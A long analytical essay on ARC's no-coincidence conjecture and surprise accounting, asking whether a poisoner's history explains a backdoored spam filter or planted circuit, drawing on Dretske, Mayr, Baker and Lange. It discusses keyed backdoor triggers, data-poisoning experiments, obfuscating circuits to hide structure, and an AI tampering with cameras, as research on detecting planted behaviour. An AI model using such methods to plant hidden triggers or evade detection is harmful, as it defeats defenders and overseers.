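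Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits lets the verifier accept weaker evidence. ARC's example is a circuit that ignores the first n wires and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases remain, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept every circuit of this kind that has P. If it cannot tell which ones do, it can accept every circuit of this kind, because hardly any random circuits ignore n wires. An accepted advice string is therefore evidence for P rather than proof, and Hilton stresses that the conjecture does not build in any proof system.

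### A planted circuit is not a counterexample

We can apply the conjecture to an adversary who plants P and hides why it holds. The derivation below follows from ARC's definitions but has not been published.

The adversary starts with a template T that plainly has P, such as the circuit that flips every wire. A public scrambling procedure takes T and a string r of random coin flips, and efficiently produces a new circuit C that computes the same function as T for every r. The adversary publishes C and keeps r secret.

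Let the advice string π consist of T, a proof that T has P, and the coins r. For the flipping template, the proof is one line. The verifier checks the proof, runs the scrambling procedure on T with r, and compares the result with C gate by gate. It accepts if every gate matches.

Every planted circuit passes with the right π. Any circuit that passes has P, because T has P and scrambling leaves the function unchanged. At most about 2^(−n) of random circuits have P, so the verifier accepts almost no random circuits. A verifier that already handles all other circuits with P can add this check, so planted circuits made this way can't refute the conjecture.

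The adversary may also invent a new scrambling procedure. π can then include the procedure and a short proof that it preserves the function. Even without this proof, a verifier designed for that one procedure would work, provided that the procedure produces only circuits with P. Every circuit the verifier accepts would then have P, whether or not anyone can prove it, so random circuits would almost never pass.

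The secrecy of r doesn't matter, because the conjecture requires only that a suitable π exists, regardless of who has it or how long it would take to find. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose a scrambling method for reversible circuits that would guarantee indistinguishability, meaning that an observer could not efficiently tell which of two equally large circuits with the same function had been scrambled. The guarantee depends on an unproven assumption about random reversible circuits. If the assumption holds, recovering the coins may be infeasible, as a later section discusses, but the advice string still exists.

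The keyed spam filter is slightly different, because nobody can state its strange behaviour without the key, whereas anyone can state P. With circuits, the secret is needed only for the explanation, so they test the critic's argument more cleanly. At least for these circuits, the adversary's choices explain the behaviour by ARC's standard, because the record includes a reason why T has P and a scrambling step that is sure to preserve it. Together these amount to a proof that C has P, presented in the order in which the adversary built C.

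### Where replaying the history stops working

An adversary with unlimited time could instead test every circuit of a given size on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs and publish one that has P but no structure anyone can see. This procedure is easy to describe, but the verifier cannot repeat the search in polynomial time, so the description cannot serve as advice. If such a circuit also had no structural explanation, it would be a counterexample.

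The critic can't produce a counterexample by describing an efficient way to make it. *refuting NCP*, a sceptic's working notes, looks for counterexamples among circuits drawn from distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and later marks those attempts "these 'don't count'". If an efficient sampler produces only circuits with P, the random coins it used to make a circuit are always a valid advice string for a verifier with the sampler built in. A commenter on ARC's post went further and argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, since the proof that a family of circuits has P could be the advice. ARC replied that this covers only constructive proofs. Someone might show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying which one.

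For a trained network, a verifier could rerun the training with the recorded data and random choices and confirm that it produces identical weights. This would show where the weights came from, but it wouldn't prove anything about the network's behaviour, because a scrambling step always leaves the function unchanged and a training step has no comparable guarantee.

In Kaneko's experiments, the models trained on the one-position rule learned it, but those trained on the dense rule didn't. The adversary trained both groups to follow a rule, so citing that training doesn't show that the rule is in the network. Showing that requires someone who knows the rule to test the finished model on new inputs, and the test works just as well without the training history.

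Exact replay is also easy to get wrong. According to *ConwayNet* (2026), Ly and Gong found that two networks with almost identical starting weights can end up disagreeing on some test images, and that the share they disagree on stops shrinking however close the starting weights are. The verifier therefore needs the exact starting weights, or a seed that regenerates them, and has to repeat the arithmetic with the same rounding.

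### How short a history has to be

A history can satisfy the conjecture's second condition without proving any behaviour at all, as long as it is shorter than the network. Suppose a network takes b bits to write down and random means that every string of b bits is equally likely. Suppose also that a history is an l-bit record from which a fixed, efficient program rebuilds the network. There are 2^l such records, and each rebuilds at most one network. The share of networks with a history is therefore at most

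2^l / 2^b = 2^(l−b).

At most 1/128 of random networks, or about 0.8%, can have a history 7 bits shorter than the network itself. A verifier that rebuilds the network from the history and checks the history's length would therefore reject more than 99% of random networks. The same calculation works for circuits. If every circuit with P had a replayable history at least 7 bits shorter than itself, ARC's conjecture would be true even if no advice string described a circuit's structure.

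ARC acknowledges that a verifier might meet its conditions without using advice that describes structure, and says it ultimately wants a structural verifier. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. A verifier that only checks for short histories would be one such reason for it to be true. This verifier would also accept many circuits without P, such as one in which every gate does nothing, because their construction is easy to describe.

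Without the time limit, short histories would always exist. At most about 2^(b−n) circuits have P, so any of them could be identified by its place in a dictionary-ordered list. That takes b − n bits, which is at least 7 fewer than the circuit itself when n is 7 or more. But to turn the number back into a circuit, the verifier would have to decide which circuits have P, one after another, and this would take exponentially long. Whether histories alone can satisfy the conjecture therefore depends on how long they take to replay.

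A fine-tuned language model's history may be far shorter than its weights. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits. If the base model, the ordinary training examples and the training program are public, the adversary's contribution could be a random seed, a secret and a small program that generates the poisoned examples. In Kaneko's one-position experiment, the secret is one of 16 positions, which takes 4 bits. Such a history easily passes the test, but the history of an honest fine-tuning run would too, because the test compares the model with random weights rather than with other trained models.

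The history can easily be too long if it has no public material to build on. Two trillion word fragments at 16 bits each take up 32 trillion bits, nearly 300 times the size of that model's weights. Part of the text can be compressed, but a training set written out in full is no longer rare evidence.

If histories can be any length, they can explain every possible network equally well. An adversary who edits the weights directly can fully describe what they did by listing the weights, which takes b bits. Data would be no better if an adversary could use it to steer training to any weights at all, which is possible for least-squares regression but unknown for deep networks. It would then be true that someone chose the data that produced the weights, but this would not be evidence that the weights were unusual. A verifier that accepted all such histories would accept every network, planted or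 random, and fail the 99% condition completely.

Historical explanations therefore need a limit on length as well as on replay time. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a finer score for explanations than a 7-bit pass mark.

### Doubts about the conjecture

The objections in the discussion of ARC's post mainly concern circuits that have P but whose construction can't be recovered. The sceptic who follows Wolfram also cites Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that the shortest proofs of some true statements are astronomically long, and expects any system of heuristic arguments to have similar gaps.

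ARC answers that most truths without a short explanation aren't surprising. If someone picks an arbitrary small program and it runs for exactly 100 steps, there need not be a reason, because some programs will. Hilton weighs a coincidence against the bits needed to specify it, and by that standard such cases need no explanation. P differs because it should not occur by chance in even one of the circuits of a given size. This answers the sceptic's examples, but it doesn't show that every sufficiently unlikely fact has a short explanation. The argument for that claim still rests on Gowers's intuition and the failure so far to find an exception.

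Another commenter asked ARC to imagine a circuit drawn at random from all the circuits that have P, and asked why that circuit should have a short explanation. ARC reported that it had tried this with small circuits, and that each had very obvious structure that made it immediately clear that P holds. It acknowledged that large circuits might be different.

The experiments are encouraging, but we would expect them to find the same structure even if the conjecture were false. Circuits with a wire that always ends up flipped make up at least ½ · 35^(−n²) of the total. From n = 8 onwards, that is more than the e^(−2ⁿ) expected by chance, and the ratio between the two grows rapidly. A random draw from the circuits with P will therefore almost always return one that is easily explained. The conjecture is about every circuit with P, so a single unexplained circuit at each of infinitely many sizes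 could refute it without ever appearing in such a sample.

ARC also has a small positive result from a simpler setting. It considered random graphs made of three groups of n points, with links only between different groups, and asked when a graph has outrageously many triangles. A typical graph in this model has around n^1.5 triangles. For graphs with more than about n^1.75, ARC found a verifier that needs only advice about as long as the graph and runs in time proportional to that length. Others extended the result to larger polygons. ARC concluded that the setting was too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits.

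*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* makes the conjecture look harder to satisfy. Under an additional assumption about how one hard problem can be translated into another, a verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits without P can be converted to reject any chosen share below 100%. The computation required may grow exponentially as the share approaches 100%, so the argument does not prove NP = coNP. The paper's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and ARC says many theoretical computer scientists agree.

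The conjecture is unlikely to be proved or refuted soon. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with P would have a short certificate and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, settling one of the biggest open problems in computer science. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

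### From circuits to neural networks

Stating the conjecture for neural networks requires random networks whose outputs behave like random ones, so that an unlikely property can be identified. Each unit in a network applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to its input. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) find that for very wide networks with random weights of a suitable scale, the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

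This happens because of how correlation passes from one layer to the next. If two inputs have uncorrelated signals at one layer, their correlation at the next is the square of the activation function's average divided by the average of its square. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives 1/π, or about 0.32. With more layers, the correlation approaches 1, so the network responds almost identically to different inputs. The S-shaped function tanh averages zero, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated and existing correlations shrink exponentially with depth. Shifting ReLU down by 1/√(2π) also makes its average zero and has the same effect.

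This result is weaker than the one for reversible circuits. It uses an approximation from physics that neglects small finite-width effects, and it shows only that the remaining dependence between outputs is polynomially small. The dependence is exponentially small for reversible circuits of polynomial size, and a network might need exponential width to match that.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, but take no position on whether it is true. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. A verifier must accept some advice for every network with this property and reject all advice for 99% of random networks.

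As stated, however, the property does not seem to be rare. A random output has n negative numbers with probability 2^(−n), and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so we expect about one violation. The chance of no violations is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2ⁿ), or about 37%, and the verifier can't accept 37% of random networks while rejecting 99%. Opposite inputs give opposite outputs in these networks, but this doesn't change the estimate. Changing the sizes would easily fix the problem. If the property concerned only the first n/2 outputs, the estimated chance of no violations would fall to e^(−2^(n/2)), which is as unlikely as ARC's version requires.

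Even a corrected version would compare a network against random weights, as the length test does. A backdoored spam filter and a clean one would both differ noticeably from random weights, and a short training history would account for either. ARC hopes for explanations of how a network produces its behaviour, but the conjecture's two conditions do not by themselves require that.

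## Explaining how a structure came about and explaining how it works

ARC's conjecture allows a history to serve as an explanation if it is short and a verifier can check it quickly. A critic can grant this and still object that the adversary's choices explain why the network has this mechanism, when the question was why the mechanism gives the outputs it does.

### Two questions about one filter

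Suppose the keyed spam filter lets through an advertisement for fake watches, and somebody asks why. Two good answers are "because the email satisfies Vₖ" and "because a spammer poisoned the training data last year". Both can be true, and giving one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. When someone moves a computer mouse and the cursor follows, moving the mouse is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming that make the cursor respond are the structuring causes. In the spam filter, the email is the triggering cause and the weights are a structuring cause.

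Structuring causes can also lie further back. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, but the structuring cause may be the electrician who wired the thermostat to respond that way. The adversary is a structuring cause in the same sense. Dretske's distinction therefore doesn't give the critic the separation they need between the weights and the adversary.

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, distinguished between proximate and ultimate causes, a distinction that suits the critic better. A proximate cause acts immediately on a living thing, as day length does when it changes a bird's hormone level. An ultimate cause is evolutionary, such as the natural selection that left birds with this response. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes Mayr's description of functional biology, which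 studies proximate causes, as concerned with "the operation and interaction of structural elements". He wrote that ultimate causes "have a history". A structural explanation of a network is proximate in this sense, while the adversary is an ultimate cause.

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues write in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* that Mayr held that the two kinds of cause address different questions and are not alternatives. Knowing why selection favoured a response to day length doesn't tell a biologist how the hormone works, so the critic is right that citing the adversary doesn't replace explaining the mechanism. But a biologist who knew the evolutionary history and none of the physiology would say that part of the explanation was missing, not that the response had no explanation.

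### Past events and fixed weights

The adversary brought about a fact about the world, that the defender's filter has certain weights, w. A filter with weights w passes a particular 1,000 spam messages. That is a fact of arithmetic, which nobody brought about and which would be true even if no one had ever trained the filter.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat networks as mathematical objects, as ARC does, but they point out that researchers study them by experiment, much as naturalists study a complex system. They look for the reasons for a network's behaviour in its internal mechanisms. On either view, it isn't obvious what a past event could contribute to an explanation.

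Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, faces the same difficulty with coincidences. A common definition of a coincidence is a surprising combination of events with no apparent causal connection, but mathematics presumably has neither events nor causes. Baker looks at proofs instead. The parts of a mathematical coincidence need separate proofs. For example, 355/113 agrees with π to six decimal places, but we have to calculate π by geometry or calculus and the fraction by long division, and neither calculation uses any part of the other.

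Baker extends this to general statements, which he counts as accidental if they have no unified proof. His example is the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. The 1976 proof used a computer to check 1,476 cases separately, so on current evidence he considers the theorem an accident. He adds that this judgement is rarely final, because someone may yet find a unified proof. A defender who sees no pattern in a filter's mistakes should be equally cautious about calling them accidental.

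Someone also chose the fraction 355/113, because they wanted a convenient fraction close to π and it was the best available. That explains why it appears in textbooks, but not why the two numbers are so close. Likewise, the adversary's work explains why the defender's filter has weights w, but not why a filter with those weights agrees with Vₖ, which is a relation between two functions. If the network computes the rule by steps unlike those in the adversary's program, the only proof that they agree may be one that checks each email separately. By Baker's test, the agreement would then be a mathematical accident, even though the adversary arranged it.

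The comparison is limited, though, because finding 355/113 only requires checking the closest fraction for each denominator up to 113. An adversary who tried unrelated filters until one happened to pass all 1,000 test messages would need about 2^6,644 attempts, so an adversary who succeeded must have used a procedure that built the agreement in. The history is therefore good evidence that the network contains some structure responsible for the agreement, even if it doesn't describe that structure.

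The record of a past event can also contain mathematics that explains how the resulting structure works. For the scrambled circuits, it contains the equation C = S(T, r), where S is the scrambling procedure, T the template and r the secret coins. Together with the proof about T, this equation explains the circuit's behavior on every input at once. The explanation doesn't depend on when the adversary ran S, and it would work just as well if someone had found T and r by accident.

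A training run also gives an equation, w = Train(D, s), where D is the dataset and s is the random seed. For a deep network, however, no known theorem lets us derive the verdict on a new email from this equation without doing the calculation. There may be a heuristic argument, since networks trained on many examples of a simple rule usually follow it. ARC accepts heuristic arguments, so this could count as an explanation when the trigger is a single odd character. The same argument would have been wrong about Kaneko's dense rule, which the models never learned.

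Baker considers whether a theory's axioms explain all its theorems, given that every proof starts from them. He compares this to citing the Big Bang as the common cause of any two events. Whether a starting point explains a result depends on the steps between them. An explanation that cites the adversary also needs the steps from the poisoning to the planted structure, and for a trained network most of those steps are the arithmetic the critic can't read.

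In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, Lange argues that we can understand mathematical coincidence only in terms of mathematical explanation. If so, investigating where the weights came from can't by itself rule out that the filter's agreement with Vₖ is a mathematical coincidence.

### When a common origin removes a coincidence

The reply works better as an explanation of what happened in the world, that the defender's filter lets through the very emails the adversary sends. In *The Inexplicability of a Coincidence*, the first chapter of his book *Causes and Coincidences*, David Owens describes someone who prays for fine weather on his wedding day and gets it. A sceptic says this was a coincidence, because the causes of the weather had nothing to do with the causes of the prayer. A believer says that the prayer caused the weather or that God arranged both. They disagree about the facts,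 but both assume that a coincidence is a combination of events with independent causes.

Crane (1996), in a review of the book, describes an example from Aristotle that is very close to data poisoning. A man eats spicy food, goes to a well to drink and meets brigands, who kill him. The meeting is a coincidence, but it would not be if one of the brigands had given him the spicy food to lure him to the well. The poisoner is like that brigand, because the key determines both how the poisoner labels the poisoned examples and which spam the poisoner later sends. The match between that spam and the filter's mistakes therefore has a common cause.

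However, Lando (2017) argues in *Coincidence and Common Cause* that the parts of a coincidence can share a cause. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, Bhogal retells Lando's main example. A boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces on a piano on one balcony and then on a piano on another, striking the high A both times. The throw caused both notes, but it is a coincidence that they were the same. Bhogal thinks this example refutes the traditional view, and lists Owens and Elliott Sober among its supporters.

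If Lando is right, the reply needs more than the fact that one person was behind both the training data and the spam. She suggests that explaining a match means showing a relationship between its parts, and that an A on the first piano doesn't make an A on the second more likely. Bhogal objects that it might. The high A is near one end of the keyboard, and a ball that hit the other end of the first piano might not have been able to reach the high A on the second. The notes would then be statistically related, but the match would still be a coincidence.

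Bhogal proposes instead that the ball's exact path is too specific to explain the match well. The path explains why the ball struck two high As, but it has nothing to do with the many other ways the notes could have matched. He contrasts this with an eighteenth-century finding that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. Listing the causes of every birth would make the pattern look like a huge coincidence. The evolutionary explanation is that more boys die in infancy and selection favours roughly equal numbers at maturity, so the pattern no longer looks like a coincidence.

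Data poisoning is more like the births example than the piano example. If the key had been different, the poisoned labels and the adversary's spam would both have changed, and the spam would still have got through. In the piano example, if the throw had been slightly harder, the two notes would probably have been different. So if training did install the rule, the common origin of the labels and the spam removes the coincidence.

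A structural explanation can't do this alone. Suppose a defender reads the whole network and finds that it computes Vₖ for one particular 256-bit key, then discovers that one spammer's emails all satisfy the rule with the same key. Nothing in the weights explains the match. If the two keys had been chosen independently at random, they would match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Only the history connects the filter to the spammer, which is the best argument for the reply.

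The critic's best argument is that the same weights would behave the same way whoever had written them. If a faulty random number generator had produced w by a fluke, the same arithmetic would still give every email the same verdict. Similarly, the man's thirst explains his walk to the well whether a brigand or his own cook seasoned the food. An adversary can explain why the mechanism fits the spam, but how the mechanism works doesn't depend on whether there was one.

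Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives the critic some support. He argues that certain explanations of physical facts rest on facts stronger than any ordinary causal law. For instance, a dealer can't share 52 cards equally among five players, and no change to the dealer or the laws of physics would make it possible. Any computer that correctly evaluates weights w on this email will answer "not spam", and this fact has the same kind of strength. But Lange also says that such an explanation may cite causes, so the critic can't use his argument to exclude the adversary from the account of what happened on the defender's server.

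### Explaining by what somebody wanted

People who cite the adversary often mean that the filter passes these emails because someone wanted it to. The former ARC researcher who described the diamond and the cameras calls such explanations teleological and thinks we can't do without them. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because its fairly competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, and we don't need to know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He argues that events in a world full of agents can't be explained concisely any other way, so an explanation of an AI's actions will have to include some steps like this.

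Such a step becomes a problem when it makes up most of the explanation. This happens with the diamond, where the AI's goal and competence fit honest protection and tampering equally well. He never found out where ARC would draw the line. He expected ARC to say that an explanation only needs to contain as much knowledge as the AI has, but he didn't understand how to make that precise. The problem gets worse if the AI builds another AI or hires people, because the explanation then depends on their goals too.

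In its 2026 reply, ARC agrees that an AI which delegates work to a new AI may be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and offers no guarantee for that case. ARC now wants an explanation of a model's own computation to describe the learned structure in enough detail to answer typical questions about the network, and saying only that a competent agent wanted the result would clearly not do that.

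A spam filter can pose the same problem. Suppose it passes every message with a certain odd line in the footer, and the defender learns that someone wanted those messages to get through. That person might be a developer who had promised a hospital that the filter would never block its appointment reminders, or a spammer who poisoned the data. The explanation is correct in either case, but the defender can't use it to decide whether to keep the behaviour or remove it.

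"Someone wanted the model to fail here" also leaves out which inputs "here" covers. The defender has seen some spam get through, but can't tell from the adversary's wish whether the rule involves one odd character or a 256-bit key. The defender also can't tell whether the adversary used labels, chosen inputs or direct edits to the weights.

Wanting a result explains getting it only if the person had a way to bring it about, so without the means, it isn't clear that the adversary's wish explains the result. Kaneko's adversary also wanted the dense rule and didn't get it. The word "competent" is used here in place of a description of the means.

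### What each explanation lets us predict

We can compare three explanations of the keyed filter by asking what would have happened if something had been different. The first is only that an adversary poisoned the data. The second adds the adversary's goal and competence. The third is the full procedure, including the program V, the key, the poisoned examples and a complete record of training. The answers below assume that training installed the rule.

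| What if … | An adversary poisoned the data | A competent adversary wanted their spam to get through | The full procedure with its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody had poisoned the data? | The filter might have behaved differently | The filter would have caught most of that spam | Retrain without the poisoned examples to find out |
| the adversary had drawn another key? | No answer | The adversary's spam would still get through | The rule with the new key gives the new triggers |
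| this email had one different word? | No answer | No answer | Compute Vₖ for the new wording |
| the defender removed half of the poisoned examples and retrained? | No answer | No answer | Retrain to find out |
| someone switched off part of the network? | No answer | No answer | No answer without running the altered network |

The full procedure answers the most questions, but it isn't necessarily the best explanation of everything. Bhogal judges explanations by their precision and robustness. Precision measures how often the explaining facts explain the outcome across the possible situations where those facts hold. Robustness measures how often they explain it across the possible situations where the outcome occurs. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "the target was scarlet" explains a peck less well than "the target was red". The scarlet explanation is no more precise, and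 it is much less robust because the pigeon would have pecked at other reds too.

An explanation that mentions only the poisoning has low precision, since most ways of poisoning a dataset would not produce this behaviour. Describing the full procedure is precise, but if we want to know why the adversary's spam gets through, the particular key is unnecessary detail, like the word "scarlet". Any of the other 2²⁵⁶ − 1 keys would have worked as well. A better explanation says that the adversary used the same key to label the poisoned examples and to write the spam, without specifying the key. To explain why this particular email gets through, however, we need to specify it.

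The adversary's goal does fairly well on both measures, at least if the adversary is competent, because it covers every key and every method of attack. But it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with the next email. Crane notes in his review that whether an explanation is good depends partly on our interests. A detective who wants to know why one spammer keeps beating the filter may be satisfied with the goal and the method, but a defender sorting incoming mail will not be.

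Even the full procedure gives accurate answers only to the extent that the network follows the rule. Someone who relied on Kaneko's dense rule, even with the secret and a complete training record, would have predicted the models' responses to new sequences little better than chance.

Answering the question about switching off part of the network requires a structural explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a description explanatorily faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network and its steps also match the network's internal activations, layer by layer. "The filter computes Vₖ" may predict every output without being faithful. A replayable training record may not help either. They observe that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the file it compresses, and a record that only rebuilds the weights has the same shortcoming.

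An adversary who edits the weights or scrambles a circuit may know how the planted mechanism works. One who only supplies data chooses the rule, but training determines how the network computes it. Even with perfect notes, that adversary would have to study the trained network, as anyone else would, to learn which parts carry out the rule.

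## What the explanation costs

A bare mention of the poisoner and a full record of the attack, key included, can both be true of the same filter. ARC has a way to compare such explanations, which it calls surprise accounting. It asks how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds whatever was surprising about the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

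Both terms are in bits. The first counts the details of the explanation that could have been otherwise and just happened to fit. The second measures how improbable the behaviour remains, given the explanation. A lower total is better, so an extra detail is worth including only if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center demonstrates the method on a small circuit. The same eight input wires feed two trees of seven gates each, one in the top half and one in the bottom, and a final gate combines their outputs. Each of these gates is either an AND, which outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which needs only one. Some wires also carry a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit seems to output TRUE for every input.

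Eight wires allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair carries a NOT gate, and in every later layer either both do or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, counting the two wires into the final gate, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer and halves at each later one, because we are still treating the choice between AND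 and OR as random. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and leaves about 91.17 bits of surprise. The 15 bits of added detail therefore reduce the surprise by barely more than 15 bits, and the new total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

The pattern becomes useful once we notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. Describing this takes 7 more bits for the seven pairs of gates. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half by De Morgan's laws, which turn the negation of an AND into an OR of negations. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

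The circuit's author chose the top half at random, with 7 choices between AND and OR and 14 choices of whether to add a NOT gate, then made a negated copy and joined the halves with an OR. The random choices total 21 bits, but they don't explain the output, because any of the 2²¹ possible top halves would have given a circuit that always outputs TRUE. The output is always TRUE because of the 23 settings the author did not leave to chance: 7 gates and 14 NOT positions in the bottom half, the final OR, and the matching treatment of the two wires that enter it. ARC doesn't give this count, but it follows from the construction. A random circuit of the same shape would have all 23 settings right about once in 8.4 million tries.

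ARC turns this comparison into a test. If the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. At the second stage the total was still 107 bits, far more than the author's 23 bits of deliberate arrangement, so there had to be more structure to find. The test is less useful to a defender because it requires some knowledge of how the behaviour was produced.

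An explanation can score well without being a proof. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, ARC doesn't expect any explanation to beat treating the outputs as random.

### The price of a planted rule

ARC has not published an account like this for a poisoned model, so this example is only an illustration. Take 1,000 borderline emails, each of which a clean filter would be equally likely to block or pass. A poisoner has installed a rule V with a 128-bit key k, and the filter now passes an email x exactly when Vₖ(x) = 1. About half of the emails get through. The explanation must account for the whole list of verdicts, which takes 1,000 bits to write down at one bit each.

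"Someone planted a secret rule" is true, but it doesn't make this list of verdicts any more likely than another, at least to a reader who can't work out the rule. Specifying the list still takes 1,000 bits.

Naming the rule and the key can give a much shorter explanation. If V is one of about a million published programs, identifying it takes 20 bits and the key takes another 128, so 148 bits determine every verdict. If the poisoner wrote V specially and describing it takes 3,000 bits, the total is 3,128 bits, which is shorter than listing the verdicts at one bit each only if there are more than 3,128 of them.

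Suppose instead that the 1,000 emails were the poisoned training examples, and the poisoner gives us a list of their labels. The list takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is the same as with no explanation. The list also doesn't help predict the next email's label.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Total for 1,000 verdicts | Total for 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
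| Someone planted a secret rule | Almost none | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| The labels of the first 1,000 emails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A published rule and its key | 148 | 148 | 148 |

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats lists of known outputs in the same way. Suppose someone estimates from a simple argument that a network outputs 0 on average, then finds that it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Without a structural reason for those results, ARC's kind of estimator may correct its answer for the hundred inputs but not for any others. ARC still considers a lookup table good enough to explain a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total. The same would apply to the examples of the dense rule that Kaneko's models memorised.

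No explanation is likely to be much shorter than 148 bits. Different keys almost always give different lists of 1,000 verdicts, so even with V known, at most one key in 1,024 could be described in 118 bits. ARC's test gives the same figure, since the poisoner's choices of program and key also come to 148 bits. The random key counts toward that total, unlike the random top half of the circuit, because a different key would have produced different verdicts.

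All of this assumes that training installed the rule perfectly. Kaneko's one-position rule predicted only 91% of the Qwen model's responses. At that accuracy, each verdict still carries about 0.44 bits, so 1,000 verdicts would leave about 436 bits unexplained. The dense rule's accuracy was about 51%. Naming its 160-bit secret would remove less than one bit of surprise from 1,000 verdicts, so the total would be nearly 1,160 bits plus the description of the rule. Citing a rule that training failed to install is therefore worse than offering no explanation, which would take about 1,000 bits here.

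### Bits that nobody can save

The figure of 1,000 bits for "someone planted a secret rule" depends on how much the reader can compute. Suppose the reader knows V but not the key, and considers all 2¹²⁸ keys equally likely. One of them produces the observed verdicts, so the list has a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁸. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the surprise is therefore at most 128 bits, and naming V without the key gives the same total of 148 bits as naming both.

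To benefit from this, the reader would have to work out which keys fit. Trying all of them at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and if V is a good keyed function, no method is fast enough to be practical. Without the key, the reader can't predict the next verdict better than chance. Knowing that someone used V therefore saves 852 bits for a reader with unlimited time, but none for a real reader. ARC's formula doesn't account for this difference, so we can't judge the explanation by its total in bits alone.

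At least four things count against a planted rule as an explanation: its length, the computation needed to check it or get answers from it, the computation needed to find it, and, less obviously, the facts it takes as given.

### Length against computation

A short explanation can be very slow to use. Michael Winer of ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to reproduce the finished network. But anyone using this program to answer a question would first have to repeat the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, starting with the short one and continuing with longer ones that run faster.

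We can compare accounts of the poisoned filter on the same scale, by length and running time. The training program, the seed and a recipe for the data might be short, but getting a verdict from them takes a full training run. The weights are long, but we can get a verdict from them immediately. V with its key is both short and fast, so it is by far the best account of the planted verdicts, but it doesn't explain how the filter handles everything else.

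Computation can also make up for something an explanation leaves out. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to identify the 10 bits, because anyone can compute the 49% by running the 1,024 cases.

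ARC's current standard, the matching sampling principle, limits both the length of an explanation and the computation needed to use it. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on random inputs, and 10,000 runs typically reduce the error to a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. The principle holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of its parameters, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined but which means that it uses the network's structure and does not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

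Replaying the training of a large model would exceed the time limit, because it takes far more computation than 10,000 runs. A historical explanation therefore has to include something that makes the replay unnecessary, as the key does for the poisoned filter.

The principle doesn't require the estimator to confirm that its explanation is accurate, whereas the no-coincidence conjecture does require this of its verifier. ARC considers a training algorithm that tries many random settings until it finds one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Someone who watched the search knows that the result is a fluke but has no short way to prove it, and ARC would allow the explanation to include this fact without proof. The same goes for parameters that an adversary selected to be as misleading as possible. If the estimator had to check such claims, ARC would give it extra time in proportion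 to the size of the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would mean roughly 112 billion times as much.

A poisoner's confession would therefore be acceptable without proof, but it would also have to improve the estimates of how often the filter passes spam. Admitting only to choosing the data wouldn't change those estimates, but disclosing that the filter passes whatever satisfies Vₖ would, provided that the poisoner also disclosed k.

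### The cost of finding it

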